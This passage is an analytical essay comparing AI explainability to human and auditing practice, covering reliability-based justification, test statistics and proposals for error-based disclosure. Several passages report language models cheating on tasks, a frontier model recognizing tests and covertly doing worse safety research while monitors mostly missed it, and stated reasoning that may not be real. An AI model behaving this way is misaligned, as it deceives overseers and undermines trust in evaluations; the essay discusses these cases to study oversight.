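One argument is that AI systems should have to explain their decisions only as well as people do. Its first premise is that people are about as opaque as neural networks, since they often misjudge their own motives and make up reasons afterward. Its second is that such reasons are still good enough for most decisions, including a judge's sentence. If both are true, an AI system that gives the same kind of reasons, for example by listing how much each factor counted, should be acceptable too. The argument was an objection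 to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which opposed using AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation."

Psychologists have good evidence for the first premise. In choice-blindness experiments, people pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most don't notice the switch, and they explain a choice they never made. According to research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described in Young (2022), people may also object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

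In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill attacks the second premise, arguing that human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes are stable, much the same in everyone, and relatively safe. AI systems differ in their data and goals, and they change quickly. Their hidden processes may therefore produce decisions that no person would make, including new forms of discrimination, and plausible reasons given for those decisions would hide the danger.

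Auditors know a lot about how actuaries go wrong. An actuary may depend too heavily on one client or trust management's data, as HIH's actuary did. But an AI system might make a mistake that no auditor has thought to look for. Hill concedes that this difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. His argument is therefore weaker for a model that an insurer has frozen and used for ten years than for one released last month.

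People also tend to act on the reasons they give. An actuary who cites medical bills as a reason this year will have to explain ignoring them next year. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people asked to choose again tended to pick the face they had defended, even though they had not chosen it the first time. A post hoc explanation such as SHAP's does not affect what the network it describes does next. Language models fall in between, because the reasoning they write can influence the answer that follows.

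Knowing the accurate reason for a system's action is sometimes not enough to fix the system. In 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and the flight software repeatedly pushed it down. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor reading explains why the software pushed the nose down, but engineers also had to know that the design relied on a single sensor before they could fix the design.

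### Reliability without explanation

Another argument, which does not depend on any comparison with people, is that one can rely on a method that has proved accurate without knowing why it works. Alex John London argued this for medicine in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, explains the argument and then disputes it.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it. London called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice," but would limit each system to the tasks it had been tested on.

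Hatherley and colleagues agree that this is a strong argument against banning opaque systems, but they do not agree that accuracy should always come first. A better diagnosis helps only if the doctor acts on it, and experts are more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful measurements. That may well be true of loan scores, but it is less helpful for reading 2,000 contracts, which no simple model can do well.

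They also doubt that post hoc explanations solve the problem, because these only approximate what a system computed and don't show that its answer is good. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help users understand how a system behaves and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate.

One medical case supports both sides. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. London takes the case to show that a system should be used only for the decision on which it was tested. But the case also supports requiring explanation, because somebody had to notice what the network had learned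 to see that predicting who would die was different from deciding whom to send home.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, gave the reliability argument a more general form. They were writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. They adapted a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A person can then be justified in believing a simulation's result without surveying the steps, provided the simulation is reliable. They list four grounds for thinking so, each with a rough equivalent in auditing:

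- **Verification and validation.** The program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements. Auditors recalculate figures and compare estimates with later events.
- **Robustness.** Substantially different models give the same result. Auditors develop an independent expectation.
- **History.** The techniques have worked before. Auditors look at how a company's past estimates turned out.
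- **Expert knowledge.** Competent people built and judged the model. Auditors consider a specialist's qualifications.

Durán and Formanek consider the last of these weak on its own. They also require each ground to be reliable itself, and admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. Auditing has a similar chain, in which the PCAOB inspects the auditors and the SEC oversees the PCAOB.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the theory to machine learning and warned against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016, two researchers trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954, where guessing would score 0.5. Durán argues that the score cannot justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account. A system may also be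 reliable only in some places. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

Durán does not settle how to weigh the grounds when they conflict, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that the theory cannot yet resolve a disagreement between a doctor and an AI system. In principle the more reliable judgment should prevail, but someone has to establish which that is. An auditor who disagrees with an AI system's reserve estimate has the same problem.

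### What a clean test record can show

If reliability is to replace explanation, the next question is how much testing it takes. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

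After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 0.1 percent. A system that failed more often than that would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
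| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The accounting bar may be good enough for loan decisions that a bank can reverse, but it is much too low if one failure in a million uses would be a disaster.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times. If rewording never changes whether the system fails, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 100, and the limit rises to about 3 percent.

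Finally, the system's actual use has to resemble the trials. Suppose the system fails on 0.1 percent of familiar cases, but 2 percent of its real cases are of a kind the testers never tried, and it fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then 1.1 percent, eleven times the limit from the trials. Another 30,000 trials of the familiar kind would not reveal this. Understanding how the system works might, by showing that it relies on something the new cases lack.

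### Six conditions in three uses

The older cases suggest six conditions that made a limited explanation tolerable. The table applies them to an AI system that estimates an insurer's loss reserve, one that decides thousands of small loan applications, and a developer's claim that its new frontier model is safe.

| Condition | Reserve estimate | Routine loan decisions | Claim that a model is safe |
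|---|---|---|---|
| The stated assumptions really produce the result | Yes, if a spreadsheet does the calculation | Partly, and testers can check by changing inputs | Not established |
| Other sources err independently | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Outcomes arrive in time | Only for claims that settle quickly | Yes for approved loans, no for refusals | Not for the worst failures |
| A licensed and liable person answers for the work | Yes, if an actuary signs | The lender is liable for the system | The developer may be liable, but no license exists |
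| The system does not adapt to being checked | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Errors are bounded and correctable | Usually | Individually yes, collectively less so | No |

The double-standard argument leaves out the written calculation behind an actuary's reserve. The actuary chooses the factors in their head, but anyone can repeat the calculation that turns them into $96.7 million. An insurer can have an AI system choose the factors and a spreadsheet do the arithmetic. The auditor still won't know whether the system chose a factor of 1.60 because of medical bills or because it suited management, but can test the factor against the insurer's claims, as with a human actuary. If a lender says it refused a bakery because of late payments, a tester can remove the late payments and see whether the refusal stands. With the frontier model, evaluators are trying to find out, among other things, whether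 its stated reasons are the real ones, and experiments on chains of thought give them grounds for doubt.

Independent sources are hard to find because sources that look separate can share data or assumptions. Durán and Formanek illustrate agreement between models with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people and the other followed travel between populations, but both used the same starting conditions, so a mistake there would have affected both. An AI reserve estimate can be compared with a chain ladder, though both may rely on the same claims data. A lender can bring in a second scoring model, but if both models learned from the same past loans, they may share the same biases. Evaluators of frontier models often use other language models to read transcripts, and these can share blind spots, much like pricing services that use the same quotes.

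A bank's trading results are known daily, but injury claims may take decades to settle. Loans go bad within a few years, but a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records don't show which refusals were wrong. Updating a system makes its past record less useful, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how updates change a system's behavior. A model that would cause harm only in a rare situation can have a perfect record until that situation arises.

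*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that algorithms cannot be held accountable for their conclusions as human witnesses can. Zerilli and colleagues thought this mattered little, because punishment exists to counter people's bad motives and machines have none. Their view was reasonable for the loan-scoring software of 2019, but some language models have since learned in training to cheat on their tasks. An actuary can sign an AI system's reserve estimate and risk losing their license if the estimate is careless, but the signature gives less assurance if the actuary cannot judge the estimate. No profession licenses people to certify that a frontier model is safe, and the worst harms could cost far more than any developer could pay.

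A chain ladder gives the same answer whether or not an auditor is watching. People often act differently when watched, so auditors make surprise visits and write directly to banks. At Infinity Q, the founder forged a contract summary once he knew which swap the auditor had picked. A frozen reserve or loan model, tested on real past cases, has little opportunity to behave differently in the test. A frontier model may recognize a test, and one covertly did worse work on safety research while its monitors mostly missed it. More trials of the same kind would not solve this, because even three million without a failure would be evidence only of how the model behaves in trials.

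An insurer can usually correct errors in a reserve because it revises the estimate every year and holds capital in case it is wrong. Several years of errors in the same direction can still ruin an insurer, as happened at HIH. A lender can reverse one bad refusal, but a single flaw in its system may affect every applicant of a certain kind, and compensation may come too late, as it did for many of the Post Office's subpostmasters. Nobody can put a comparable limit on the harm a powerful model might do if the claim that it is safe is wrong.

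### Comfort without knowledge

The accounting scholar Michael Power questions whether audits deserve this much trust, arguing that an audit can reassure people without telling them much. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes his description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable." An organization creates records that an auditor can check, and the auditor checks those records instead of the work. For example, a lender might require its staff to tick a box after reviewing each of an AI system's decisions. An auditor could confirm that staff had ticked every box without learning whether anyone had read the applications. The paper also quotes Brian Pentland, another scholar of auditing, who wrote that audits put things into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with."

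Some evidence on company audits supports Power's view. Griffith's interviews suggested that auditors used valuation specialists more for comfort than for insight. HIH's directors took comfort from an auditor who had seen only extracts from the actuary's reports.

The defense is that audits improve what companies report even when auditors understand only part of it. AIG, for example, dropped its $3.6 billion adjustment after its auditor challenged how it valued its swaps. But one example cannot show how often this happens, and in Cannon and Bedard's study, companies seldom changed the difficult fair values.

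In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides evidence for both sides. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

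The experiment suggests that audits can produce knowledge if the auditor is independent and someone checks the auditor's work. This is harder to arrange for AI because nobody can directly measure whether a model would sabotage its developer next year, whereas a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney. Evaluators could at least repeat each other's tests if developers gave more than one group the necessary access.

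### Positions in between

Most participants in this debate want some explanation, but not a full one. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) asks for "justification to an extent" from people and machines alike. Zerilli and colleagues would require more when the stakes are higher. Certification might be enough for a system that recommends films, while one that helps decide on parole would also need regular independent reviews of its performance. They would even accept a stricter standard for AI than for people if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory, because it could then meet that standard.

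Matching the standard to the stakes makes sense, and auditors already do more work where the risk is higher. But an explanation may not be available even when the stakes are high. If a hospital or government insists on level 5 for its most serious decisions, it cannot use today's neural networks for them. That leads to more mistakes if a less accurate person decides instead. The requirement is much easier to defend if the alternative is to wait.

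In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) would instead let errors determine how much a company has to disclose. They argue that companies can use trade secrecy, or the fear that applicants will game the system, as an excuse to hide poor or self-serving decisions. Error rates can be published without revealing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 4 percent of creditworthy applicants in one district and 12 percent in another. Under their proposal, such a strong disparity would create a rebuttable presumption that the lender should disclose more, for example about its training data. A lopsided pattern of errors, such as many wrongful refusals and few wrongful approvals, could have the same effect.

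Their proposal resembles the Basel back-test, in which a bank has to explain its exceptions only when there are too many. The proposal suits routine decisions, though the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse in order to estimate its wrongful refusals. It suits frontier models less well, because their first visible error might be a serious one.

Interpretability can also be one source of corroboration among several. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, since outsiders can check a system's data, logs and documents even if nobody can explain its outputs. They still consider explainability an important aid to an audit. A partial reading of a model's internal activity could help in the same way, mainly because it may fail for different reasons than a behavioral test. For example, if a model behaves well but the reading suggests that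 it has recognized that it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence.

Evaluators would first need evidence that the readings are reliable, since Yoo found that an AI auditor cited irrelevant readings almost as often as relevant ones. They could plant a known flaw in some copies of a model, give all the copies to a team that doesn't know which ones have it, and count how often the team correctly judges from the readings whether a copy has the flaw.
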